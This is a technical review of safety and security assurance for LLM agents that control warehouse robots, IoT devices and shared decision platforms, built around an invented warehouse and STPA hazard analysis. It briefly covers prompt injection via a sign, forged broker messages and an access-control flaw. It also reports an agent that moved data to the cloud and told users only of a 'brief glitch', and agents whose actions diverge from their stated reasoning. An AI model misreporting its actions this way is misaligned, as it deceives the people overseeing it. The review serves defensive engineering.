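# Assuring Autonomous AI Agents in Robotics, IoT Networks and Shared Decision Platforms

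## The systems, their messages and the terms

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to interpret a situation, choose actions and carry them out through tools or machines. In most current designs the model is a large language model (LLM), the kind behind chat assistants. Engineers now connect these agents to robots, door locks, warehouse planning systems and one another. Assuring such a system means showing, before anyone relies on it, that it is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. The result is an assurance case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. Much of the difficulty comes from the messages between agents, because one agent acts on what another has sent, and that action may unlock a door or move several hundred kilograms of goods.

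The older literature uses "agent" more broadly. In *A Survey on Challenges and Emerging Frontiers of Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen-Thi-Mai, Nguyen-Thi-Van and colleagues include robots and Internet of Things (IoT) devices (everyday or industrial objects with a network connection) if they run on their own, communicate, react to changes and pursue goals. The narrower sense works better here because a lamp that obeys a command fails in different ways from a model that decides when to send it. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in a home system they built, where lights, cameras and sensors are simple endpoints with fixed behaviour and only the software that manages them counts as an agent.

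### From a goal to a movement

A sensor measures something, and an actuator, such as a motor, a valve or the bolt of a lock, does physical work. Between them, a planner, here usually an LLM, chooses what to do, and a controller, which is conventional software, moves the machine. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole loop as a chain.

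The system takes in the user's task, the stored history and the current observation. It uses them to build a picture of the world, reasons about it and forms a plan. The planner produces only this plan, and a translation step then converts it into executable software calls, scripts or motor commands, as *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes. The controller then takes over. The resulting action changes the state of the robot and then its surroundings, which the sensors observe at the next step.

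*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm that divides the work between LLM agents and a conventional motion planner. One LLM agent breaks the task into steps, and a second converts each step into a specific command, such as a movement relative to the arm's current position. MoveIt2, the motion-planning package, then calculates the joint angles and a collision-free path. The LLM never computes a trajectory, so even a bad plan has to go through collision avoidance. Collision avoidance doesn't catch mistakes about the task itself, however, so the arm can still carry the wrong box to the wrong place.

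Speed is the other reason for the split. According to *TypeGo* (2026), a robot starts late and cannot recover from scene changes if it waits for a complete plan, but stalls between steps if it queries the model before each one. To avoid these problems, TypeGo runs several LLM loops in parallel at different levels of detail, with a separate reflex layer for fast reactions.

Some newer models remove the boundary between planner and controller. A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and an instruction directly into movement, and Liu and colleagues point out that the world picture, the reasoning and the plan may then never appear in a form that anyone can inspect. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks proposed actions during operation and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. It fits naturally between a planner and a controller, so it is harder to place in a model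 that combines them.

### Robot teams, device networks and decision platforms in 2026

In a robot team, several machines share a job. In CoMuRoS, the system in *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025), a central LLM receives a goal from a person and assigns tasks, and another LLM on each robot writes code and classifies events. *DynaHMRC* (2026) instead uses decentralised coordination, in which the robots' agents message one another. Such messaging is called peer dialogue when there is no central planner.

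CoMuRoS and DynaHMRC are both research prototypes. CoMuRoS's developers compared six LLM-based multi-robot systems from 2024 and 2025 and found that five had run on real hardware, but only their own had shown robots replanning on hardware in response to events. The comparison favors their system, but it also gives a fair idea of how young the field is. DynaHMRC's robots sometimes sent their partners the same message repeatedly.

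Commercial robot fleets are much larger and, so far, more conventional. Amazon has put more than a million robots into its warehouses, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. Its Proteus vehicle moves carts weighing close to 400 kg at 25 US centres, as FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots* reports. In June 2026, Amazon unveiled a version that takes instructions in plain language. It was then still in laboratory pilots, with a European launch due in the first half of 2027.

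Device networks are further along, at least in the home. Zhan and colleagues list SwitchBot's AI Hub, a smart-home hub on sale with local AI, and an interface that lets conversational agents use the functions of Home Assistant, a home-automation platform. Their own installation, in daily use but built for research, has three agents, each on a different LLM. Together the agents manage lights, switches, motion sensors and a camera.

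In industry, the equivalent networks are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. For factories, *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes designs that place an LLM above fast controllers trained by trial and error. The reported gains for LEHCA, one of its leading examples, were in the video game StarCraft rather than on a production line.

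A decision platform is a shared system on which several agents, usually with people, pool information and settle on a decision that others carry out. It suits tasks such as dispatching vehicles, planning deliveries and operating a power grid. Nguyen-Thi-Mai and colleagues describe multi-agent systems that model a grid's producers and consumers, which is very different from LLM agents operating the grid. Amazon's Project Eluna is a closer commercial parallel. This agentic system uses live and historical data from across a building to recommend, for example, where to move staff before a bottleneck forms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced a pilot at one centre in Tennessee, with managers still making the decisions. It also presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robot arms. Announcements are weak evidence of use, however, and four months later Amazon added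 a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in operations.

The products of 2026 mostly give advice or switch household devices on and off, while teams of LLM agents that jointly direct heavy machines are, on this evidence, still found only in laboratories.

### A warehouse as the running example

The examples from here on come from a warehouse that does not exist. Eight ground vehicles move carts of up to 400 kg along numbered aisles where people also work. Three drones fly inspection rounds. Doors and sensors sit on the same local network, and one of the doors closes off a store for high-value goods. A planning platform runs five agents:

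- the **task agent** assigns transport jobs
- the **traffic agent** sets routes
- the **inspection agent** interprets drone images and sensor readings
- the **door agent** opens and locks doors
- the **energy agent** schedules charging and maintenance

A human supervisor sees the agents' proposals and can approve, change or stop them. Every vehicle and drone has a conventional controller. It remains open for now whether the machines also carry their own agents, and who coordinates whom.

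### One message, from camera to wheels

Drone 2 photographs a pallet that has fallen across aisle 7. The inspection agent interprets the image and publishes a message. In the home system of Zhan and colleagues, a message has five fields: the sender's identity, the message type, a timestamp in microseconds, a correlation number that links it to related messages, and the content, which in this example would be "aisle 7 blocked".

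The message goes to a message broker, a server that passes messages from devices that publish them to devices that subscribe. IoT networks usually use the MQTT protocol for this. The broker puts the message in the traffic agent's inbox and, in the arrangement Zhan and colleagues use, a copy goes to a channel that a person can watch. The traffic agent's model combines the content with its own information about the floor and sends vehicle 4 a route through aisle 9. The vehicle's controller checks the path, brakes and turns.

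Zhan and colleagues measured the time from an agent's command to a confirmed change in a device 150 times. The mean was about 117 milliseconds: 36 to reach the broker, 29 to read the device's current state, 28 to switch it and 24 to confirm the change. These figures exclude the time a model takes to choose the command. Nguyen-Thi-Mai and colleagues cite delays of 500 to 800 milliseconds for LLM-based multi-agent systems. A vehicle at walking pace covers about a metre in that time.

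### Delivery and meaning

A message can be lost or corrupted in transit, or it can arrive intact and still mislead. In *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Weaver separated three questions: how accurately symbols are transmitted, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how the message affects the receiver's conduct.

Industrial engineers have an established list of eight message delivery errors, set out in the international standard IEC 61784-3. The OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of a specification for industrial data exchange, matches each error with the checks that detect it. The warehouse examples in the table are invented.

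| Delivery error | In the warehouse | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | "Aisle 7" arrives as "aisle 1" | Data integrity check |
| Unintended repetition | An old "open door" command arrives again | Running number, timeout |
| Incorrect sequence | "Resume" arrives before "stop" | Running number |
| Loss | The blocked-aisle message never arrives | Running number, timeout |
| Unacceptable delay | It arrives after vehicle 4 has entered the aisle | Timeout |
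| Insertion | An extra message enters the stream | Running number |
| Masquerade | Another source passes for the inspection agent | Running number, sender identity, integrity check |
| Wrong address | Vehicle 3 receives vehicle 4's route | Sender identity |

The receiving software discards faulty messages. If errors become too frequent, it stops passing on real readings and supplies a preset fail-safe value instead. The scheme's integrity check is a checksum, which detects errors caused by noise on the line but does little against deliberate forgery, because anyone who can write a message can compute a matching checksum. Protecting against forgery requires authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it.

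Delays can be much longer than the timings above. When Zhan and colleagues switched off the Wi-Fi of an agent running on a phone, contact returned after 35.7 seconds. Rebuilding the network connection took nearly all of that time, since the MQTT software alone reconnects in about 9 milliseconds. The backup route was a developer's USB link, and the researchers expect a mobile network to take over faster.

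None of these checks helps when the content is wrong. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes messages that software can still read even though their content is incomplete, stale, corrupted or attached to the wrong thing. "Aisle 7 blocked" may arrive correctly formatted ten minutes after staff cleared the pallet. The traffic agent may number the aisles from the other end and apply the message to the wrong one. The claim may also have been false from the start, because the drone photographed a shadow or because someone put up a sign and the agent followed its text as a legitimate instruction (prompt injection). To tell these cases apart, the receiver needs provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what evidence supports it.

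*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a less obvious failure, in which an agent's actions do not match the reasoning it has given to others. For example, the traffic agent announces that it will avoid aisle 7 and the door agent opens the doors along aisle 9, but vehicle 4 drives into aisle 7.

Agents can also end up with different versions of a task even when every message is delivered correctly. Zhan and colleagues' agents copied whole task descriptions into their messages instead of pointing to one shared file, and within minutes the copies no longer matched.

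An agent can sometimes recover from a transmission error by checking whether the message makes sense. In *AgentComm* (2026), a base station sent a robot a tidying list over a noisy radio link, and the coordinates of the sink arrived as "62.5". The robot's agent flagged the number, suggested that a comma was missing and asked for the correct position. If a 2 had become a 3 instead, the position would have looked plausible and the agent would have had no reason to question it.

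Estimates of how often each layer fails depend heavily on who is counting. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), communication accounts for only 2.6% of the problems developers reported, most often badly formatted messages and failed connections. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an empirical study in which miscoordination between agents made up roughly one in three failures. The most likely explanation is that a malformed message produces an error and then a bug report, whereas a misunderstanding produces neither and is found when someone reads the agents' exchanges. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 456 recorded runs with failures of communication or deliberation. In 186 an agent contributed little or nothing, in 156 the agents let weak reasoning pass or neglected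 good evidence, and in 98 they worked from different interpretations of the task. None of these categories describes a lost or altered message.

If the inspection agent sends "blocked" to the traffic agent and "clear" to the door agent, engineers call this a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave arbitrarily, including by sending conflicting messages to different peers. If all five agents run on the same model, they may misread the same photograph in the same way. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together.

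### The door that locks when its controller fails

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. Security is the protection of information and control against deliberate interference. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job correctly for a stated time under stated conditions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard account, words these slightly differently. It defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, reliability as continuity of correct service, and security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

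The three can conflict, for example at the door to the high-value store. If its controller fails and the door locks, thieves are kept out and security is preserved, but a worker is trapped if the door also locks from the inside. *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, requires that employees can always open an exit route door from the inside without keys, and bans any device on it that could hinder escape if the device fails.

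Lock makers call a door "fail secure" if it locks when power or the controller fails, and "fail safe" if it unlocks. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that both terms describe only the outside of the door, so a fail-secure door can keep strangers out and still let people inside leave.

In a power cut, a fail-secure lock also keeps out a colleague who runs to help. NIH therefore recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, but not where people may need to get in quickly in an emergency, and mentions a key override for rescuers. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of US military building criteria, warns that a magnetic lock that releases in a power cut can leave an unstaffed site unsecured until guards arrive or the power returns.

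A more reliable controller fails less often, but when it does fail, the door still has to end up either locked or unlocked. Vehicle 4 usually has a safe state, which is a condition the system can enter and hold without causing harm. It makes a controlled stop and waits. No state of the door is safe for everyone, so its designer has to decide in advance who is likely to be on each side.

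## Why failed communication costs more in these systems

If a forged message opens the high-value store in the example warehouse, a corrected message can lock the door a second later, but the goods may already be gone. Some errors in purely digital systems are also permanent, such as a leaked file, but more often an administrator can restore a backup or reverse a booking and lose only a few hours of work. Errors are harder to undo when agents control machines. Some of their actions are final, moving machines leave little time for a correction, and a machine that goes wrong may hit another one. The machines in a large fleet also share weaknesses, and people act on a platform's decisions without seeing the evidence behind them.

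### Acts that no later message can undo

Zhan and colleagues sent messages with no sender, messages with a false sender, and repeats of old commands to the message broker of their home system, which accepted them all. The researchers warn that a forged "unlock door" command would take effect in about 117 milliseconds, before any person could step in.

They timed that figure on lights, however, and their installation had no door lock. They estimate that a lock takes about 500 milliseconds to move and a motorised valve one to two seconds. A solid-state relay, an electronic switch with no moving parts, takes less than 5 milliseconds. A person is too slow to stop the lock, but software might manage it. If a runtime monitor detects the command after 117 milliseconds, it has about 380 milliseconds left to cancel it. That is enough time to apply a fixed rule, such as never unlocking the store while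 the alarm is set, but not for a second LLM to assess the command, since LLM-based multi-agent systems typically take 500 to 800 milliseconds.

How reversible an action is also depends on what happens before someone notices it. A door left unlocked for one second is probably harmless, but if it stays unlocked overnight, thieves may empty the store. A moving load may leave no time to notice the mistake. A 400 kg cart at 2 m/s carries 800 joules, about as much as an 80 kg weight dropped one metre, and if it hits a worker, the injury is immediate.

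### How far a vehicle travels before it stops

Suppose vehicle 4 travels at 2 m/s, somewhat faster than most people walk, and brakes at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance has two parts. The vehicle first covers some ground at full speed while the order to stop is on its way, and then some more while it brakes:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here d is the stopping distance, v the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate. Braking alone takes 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m, and each second of delay adds 2 m.

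| Delay | What takes the time | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.117 s | A command reaches a device and the device confirms it | 0.23 m | about 1.2 m |
| 3 s | A planner works out what to do | 6 m | 7 m |
| 35.7 s | An agent loses Wi-Fi and regains contact | 71.4 m | about 72 m |

The first and last delays were measured on a home-automation testbed, and the 3-second planning delay is assumed. The 72 m figure applies to a vehicle that keeps following its last order while out of contact, which a careful designer would not allow.

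Once the delay exceeds half a second, it adds more to the stopping distance than braking does, so better brakes help less and less. By the same formula, if a worker steps out 4 m ahead, the vehicle must begin to brake within (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5 seconds. A planner that needs 3 seconds is too slow, however good its plan is. At 1 m/s the vehicle would stop in 3.25 m even after a 3-second delay, so the worker would be safe, but every trip would take twice as long.

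Average delay is a poor measure of this risk. On the testbed, 95% of commands finished within 152 milliseconds. A command that takes that long adds only 7 cm to the stopping distance compared with one that takes the mean time, but a single loss of Wi-Fi adds 71 m. Zhan and colleagues point out that an attacker who can disrupt the network gains a predictable period in which nobody can monitor the agent or send it commands.

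### Three robots and a fire at Erith

When machines share a space, each one's position affects the plans of all the others. Eight vehicles form 28 pairs, and any pair could collide if either vehicle's reported position is wrong.

Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells warehouse technology, uses far more robots. They run on a grid of rails above stacks of storage bins. Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, to which Ocado's then technology chief contributed, describes the company's warehouse at Erith in south-east London, which had two grids, each with more than 1,700 robots. The robots passed one another at 8 m/s with less than 10 mm between them, and a central system contacted each one ten times a second. The BBC's *The Ocado robot swarms that pack your shopping* gives a top speed of 4 m/s and a gap of 5 mm. The two speeds are compatible if Ingenia's is the combined speed of two robots going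 in opposite directions. At 4 m/s, a robot moves 40 cm between contacts.

The central system clears each robot to move to a specific place, and each robot reports a square as free when it leaves. According to Ingenia, this prevents collisions even if a robot breaks down without warning. The method handles lost messages well, because a robot that receives no clearance should wait. A false report is more dangerous, because the system may send a second robot into a square that the first still occupies.

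On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's Erith warehouse and a fire broke out. Bateman (2021), in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, reports that about 800 staff left the building and that the fire brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters. Nobody was hurt. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reports damage to less than 1% of the grid.

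The business losses were out of proportion to the damage. Ocado Group estimated in its *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) that it had lost around 300,000 orders, or £35 million in revenue, to the disruption by the end of August. It resumed filling orders from the site within a week but didn't expect full capacity until the end of November, partly because of temporary safety measures.

Ocado has said that the collision caused the fire, but not why the robots collided. Its statements are as consistent with a mechanical fault as with a bad message. A central machine-learning system directed the robots, so no language-model agent was responsible. Erith is therefore evidence only of consequences, showing that a fault involving three machines out of thousands can empty a building and disrupt deliveries for months.

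An earlier fire shows how much the outcome also depends on containment. In February 2019, a fault in a battery charging unit set fire to the plastic lid of a robot at Ocado's warehouse in Andover, and the building burned down. TheBigRedGuide, a fire-industry site, cites the fire authority's finding that a delay in calling the fire service and a decision to turn the sprinklers off helped the fire grow. At Erith, the sprinklers worked and the warehouse was not lost. Ocado had introduced many of its fire precautions after a safety review in 2019.

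### One credential and 7,000 vacuums

In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a video game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Azdoufal extracted a security token that should have proved only that he owned his device. The servers accepted it for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

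A message broker can restrict who may use each of its channels, called topics. According to *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, DJI's broker had no such restrictions, so anyone with one valid token could read other devices' traffic. PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* reports that Azdoufal's program collected data from thousands of vacuums every three seconds, including their cleaning routes and obstacles they had met. He could also switch on their cameras and microphones. He used a serial number to find a journalist's vacuum in another country, saw that it was cleaning the living room and produced an accurate map of the home.

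DJI's home batteries, which store up to 22.5 kWh when fully expanded, were also exposed. They used the same infrastructure as the vacuums, and Malwarebytes notes that they appeared in the traffic.

Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company had already found the problem in an internal review in late January and has seen no evidence of misuse of user data. It doesn't give the number of affected devices, which SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* puts at 6,700.

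DJI's servers had failed to check which devices a user was allowed to access. The AI assistant helped to find this flaw, but no language-model agent caused it. The same mistake could occur in any fleet that communicates through a broker. In the example warehouse, it might let a technician's tablet that should control only vehicle 4 send commands to all eight.

A weakness shared by many devices is worse than many separate ones, even when the average number of failures is the same. Suppose each of 7,000 devices has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being open to intruders in a given year. If the faults are independent, about seven devices will be open in a typical year. If all the devices share one possible weakness, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance, the long-run average is still seven, but in almost every year none will be open, and in one year out of a thousand all 7,000 will be. A warehouse can keep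 a spare for one broken vehicle, but the spare won't help if it has the same fault as the rest of the fleet.

Robots other than the Romo have also been compromised. In 2024, according to Malwarebytes, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities, shouted slurs through the speakers and used the machines to chase pets. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported that Azdoufal had been able to access 13 million conversations across what appeared to be the manufacturer's entire active fleet.

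One advantage of a uniform fleet is that the manufacturer can repair every device at once. DJI told Popular Science (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*) that it had deployed two updates, on 8 and 10 February, and that owners didn't have to do anything. Industrial robots often can't be repaired this way. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software for Universal Robots' arms, which work alongside people. The flaw affected every release before 5.25.1 and let an attacker run commands on a robot's controller without logging in. Each customer had to install the repair. An attacker first had to reach the robot over the network, and firewalls normally block access from the internet. No attacks were known at the time of disclosure.

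With a central server, one mistake can affect the whole fleet but can also be repaired quickly. Separate installations limit the spread of a mistake but leave some machines unpatched for longer. Automatic updates also give attackers a possible way into every device. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) lists update channels, credentials and cloud services among attackers' likely targets.

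### Decisions that arrive without their reasons

Suppose the traffic agent closes aisle 7 so that a worker can remove the fallen pallet. The planning platform shows "aisle 7 closed to vehicles", and the worker walks in. The agent's decision is correct, but vehicle 4 has lost its connection and never received the new route. The worker's screen looks the same whether every vehicle has confirmed the closure or the traffic agent has only announced it.

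A person in this position seems to reduce the danger but adds to it. If the worker had seen only a drone photograph and an unanswered message, they would probably have looked down the aisle first. The platform's short, confident statement removed that reason for caution. The supervisor may be misled in a similar way, because five agents recommending a route look like five independent opinions even if they all rely on the same photograph.

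Published evidence for this mechanism is thinner than for the others, but Zhan and colleagues found two examples in their home system. In the first, they deliberately sent an agent more sensor data than its local model could process. The agent's software switched to a cloud service, so household data left the local network. The agent told its users only that there had been a "brief glitch", and the messages between agents looked normal. The researchers discovered the switch by monitoring the network's address lookups, which few users would do.

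In the second example, an agent took part in an experiment through the message broker, but its separate chat session with people had no record of it. Anyone who asked about the experiment in that chat would have received an honest but wrong answer. Records can also arrive too late. If an agent acts just before it loses its connection, the log entry may not appear for more than 35 seconds, and until then a supervisor sees an outdated floor plan. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s could by then be about 70 m from where the screen shows it.

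More detail on the screen would help only up to a point. A supervisor who has to read the evidence behind every route will slow the whole warehouse down, and may stop reading after a few hundred routine approvals. It makes more sense to show the basis of a decision when someone is about to rely on it for their safety, as the worker does in aisle 7.

### When a bad message does no harm

All of these mechanisms depend on how the machine and its surroundings are built. If vehicle 4 has a laser scanner that detects obstacles 4 m ahead and triggers the brakes directly within 0.1 seconds, it stops in 1.2 m whether the traffic agent's message is late, false or missing. A false "aisle 7 clear" message then causes only a wasted trip. The scanner must be independent of the planner, because the original danger would return if the planner could switch it off or a shared fault disabled both. The scanner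 also can't detect obstacles around a corner, and it doesn't protect the door to the high-value store.

Physical limits work in a similar way. A cart whose motor cannot exceed 0.5 m/s has at most one sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 2 m/s, even if the planner's command is higher, but the trip takes four times as long. Another option is to fence people out. The BBC reports that people cannot enter Ocado's grid, so a collision there doesn't directly endanger anyone, although the Erith fire still forced hundreds of people to leave the building.

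Low speed and low weight often keep the damage small. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* describes two crashes in the same week, in which robots from different companies broke bus shelter glass. Both companies said nobody was hurt. One gives its robots' top speed as about 5 miles per hour (2.2 m/s), close to the speed of vehicle 4 in the calculation above.

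In October 2026, however, a small delivery robot failed to stop at a red light in Tallinn, Estonia. DCNews' *Un robot de livrări a provocat un accident de autobuz* reports that a bus driver swerved to avoid it, standing passengers fell and nine people were injured. The bus hit the robot, which then drove on. Its manufacturer, Starship Technologies, has opened an internal investigation, and it isn't known whether communication played any part. The robot carries loads of up to 15 kg, and the same error might have passed unnoticed on an empty pavement. Stopping is not always harmless either, since a robotaxi that stalls on a public road can block the traffic behind it.

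## Analysing the hazards and deciding what the agents may do

To keep vehicle 4 from hurting anyone, its designers need to know which commands could make it dangerous, and in what circumstances. They can find out using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in *STPA Handbook*. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or machine gave the wrong command for that moment or gave none when one was needed. Engineers can start the analysis while the system exists only as a design, and according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) it also helps with systems already in use. Once they have listed the dangerous commands and their causes, they can decide which commands an AI agent may give on its own.

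### From losses to unsafe commands

The analysis begins with the losses that the operator wants to avoid. For the warehouse, these are an injury, a theft from the high-value store, damage to goods or the building, and a long interruption of deliveries. The engineers then list the hazards that could lead to these losses. VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes a hazard as a state that precedes a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. A vehicle moving in an aisle where someone is working is therefore a hazard, but a worker's carelessness is not, because designers do not control it. Each hazard yields a safety constraint, which for the moving vehicle is that no vehicle moves in an aisle while a person is in it.

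The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run down and feedback runs up. In the warehouse, the supervisor is at the top, followed by the five agents, the controllers, and then the motors, brakes and door bolts. Position reports and drone images go up as feedback. A serious gap is already visible in the diagram, before anyone has analysed a message, because no arrow leads from the worker in aisle 7 to anyone. The traffic agent can learn about the worker only if a drone happens to fly past and the inspection agent reports it.

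In the third step, the engineers ask when each command would be unsafe. Thomas (2020) gives four possibilities, shown in the table for the command "hold vehicle 4 outside aisle 7".

| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | A worker is in aisle 7 and the traffic agent sends no hold |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The hold stops vehicle 4 in front of a fire exit |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The hold arrives after vehicle 4 has entered the aisle |
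| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The traffic agent lifts the hold while the worker is still inside |

Every example includes a circumstance, because the same hold can protect a worker in one place and block an escape route in another.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about, which involves looking for more than broken parts. INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, gives the example of a spacecraft whose leg sensors produced a false signal as it extended its landing legs. The software interpreted the signal as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software's requirements had not mentioned the false signal, so the program worked as its designers had specified. A search for components that might fail would probably have missed this problem.

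STPA gives no probabilities, so engineers can't use it to decide which cause to deal with first. It also covers only what they include in their diagram of the system. If they leave out the technician's tablet that can send commands to the vehicles, they won't find the hazards it could cause.

### How a command comes to be wrong

An agent chooses commands using its picture of the world, which STPA calls a process model. Thomas (2013) points out that accidents often occur when this model is incorrect. The traffic agent's process model includes a record of which aisles are free, and messages keep that record up to date. A wrong command can therefore start with a message that is not delivered properly or is misunderstood.

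For message delivery, engineers can take the eight errors that IEC (2021) lists in its standard 61784-3, from corruption to a wrong address, and ask what each would do to every arrow in the drawing. Whether anyone notices a lost message can depend on the arrow's direction. If the network loses the hold command sent down to vehicle 4, the traffic agent can detect the loss because it expects a confirmation. The OPC Foundation combines a timeout with a receipt in this way. But if the network loses the report that a worker has entered the aisle, the loss goes unnoticed because nobody was expecting the report.

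If a sensor transmits only when it detects a person, an empty aisle and a cut cable both produce no message. The sensor should instead report at a fixed interval, such as once a second, so that a missing message is a warning. This adds network traffic and means the aisle closes whenever the Wi-Fi falters.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is a good starting point for analysing failures of meaning, though no checklist for them has the standing of the IEC's. The report, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, covers agents controlled by one organisation, as in the warehouse. It describes six failure modes and illustrates them with invented cases.

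In one case of communication failure between agents, an agent that manages a power grid tells an agent that writes public announcements, "Substation 7 is now stable," meaning that the substation is no longer about to fail. The second agent takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power as usual. Thousands of them switch on their appliances, which overloads the substation and causes a worse blackout than before.

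A cascading reliability failure starts with an odd mistake by an otherwise capable agent. In the report's example, a forecasting agent that handles complex market data well misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing, production and shipping agents then order, schedule and book for ten times the real demand, and none of them checks the number. With conformity bias, the other agents also repeat the claim to one another, so it seems better supported each time. Monoculture collapse is the common-cause failure of agents that run on similar models, and it can occur even when the agents don't communicate.

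An agent with deficient theory of mind misjudges what its peers know, need or will do. For example, the inspection agent might not mention a worker in aisle 7 because nothing in its instructions connects workers with the traffic agent's routes. Mixed motive dynamics arise when the agents' goals conflict. If the operator scores the traffic agent on delivery times and the inspection agent on the number of aisles covered, neither has much reason to ask for a second check of aisle 7.

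### What the counts of agent failures can tell a designer

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) is an attempt to count how often different failures occur. Six experts studied 150 records of agents at work, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. The researchers used these records to develop MAST, a list of 14 failure modes. To test the definitions, three annotators labelled 15 records in several rounds and revised the wording until they largely agreed. Their final Cohen's kappa was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An LLM then labelled the full collection. Its agreement with human experts was lower but still good, at 0.77.

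The current version of the study, from October 2025, covers 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks. The shares of the individual failure modes add up to about 44% for system design, 32% for misalignment between agents and 24% for inadequate checking of results. The most common modes were repeating a step (15.7%), taking actions that didn't match the stated reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising that a task was complete (12.4%). Withholding crucial information accounted for less than 1%.

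These percentages should not go into a risk calculation for a warehouse, because they come from agents that wrote software, solved maths problems and did general computer tasks, mostly on models from 2024 and early 2025. The same failure would also do different damage in a warehouse. Repeating a step wastes some time when an agent is programming, but a door agent that repeats "unlock" may open the high-value store after the vehicle has left.

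The study's experiments are more useful, because they changed the design of a system while keeping the same model. In ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, one agent could end a discussion without the consent of the agent acting as chief executive. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, which contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success. Adding a check of the finished program against its original purpose improved task success by 15.6%. Existing checks had often been superficial. One chess program passed because its code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Warehouse software would have the same flaw if it checked that the message "aisle 7 clear" had the right format but not that the aisle was clear.

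Such checks are still necessary with better models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents represented different people or organisations in tasks such as legal work, customer service and contract negotiation. No agent in any run returned to a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. Some agents noticed a contradiction and did nothing about it. The researchers relied heavily on automated labelling and claim only to show which failures occur, not how often. None of the agents controlled a robot, but a designer would still be unwise to assume that the traffic agent will question "aisle 7 clear" unless it is required to.

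### "Aisle 7 clear", and then a person enters

Suppose staff have removed the fallen pallet. At 10:00:00, drone 2 photographs the empty aisle, and the inspection agent publishes "aisle 7 clear". At 10:00:12, a worker walks in from the far end. At 10:00:20, the traffic agent, which has received no further updates, lifts the hold and sends vehicle 4 through.

The inspection agent's message was true when sent and arrived intact, and every component worked as intended. In STPA's terms, the traffic agent stopped the hold too soon because its process model was 20 seconds out of date.

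An expiry time seems the obvious remedy, but it would solve only part of the problem. Assume that the aisle is 30 m long, so that vehicle 4 needs 15 seconds to cross it at 2 m/s, and that people enter at random, six times an hour on average. The probability that at least one person enters during a period of T seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the average number of entries per second, here 6/3600. From the photograph to the moment the vehicle leaves the aisle, T is 20 + 15 = 35 seconds, and P is about 5.7%. If the vehicle set off at the very instant of the photograph, T would still be 15 seconds and P about 2.5%. With 100 crossings a day, even a perfectly fresh message would leave two or three occasions on which a person walks into an aisle with a moving vehicle in it. Few of these would end in a collision, but no operator should accept them as routine.

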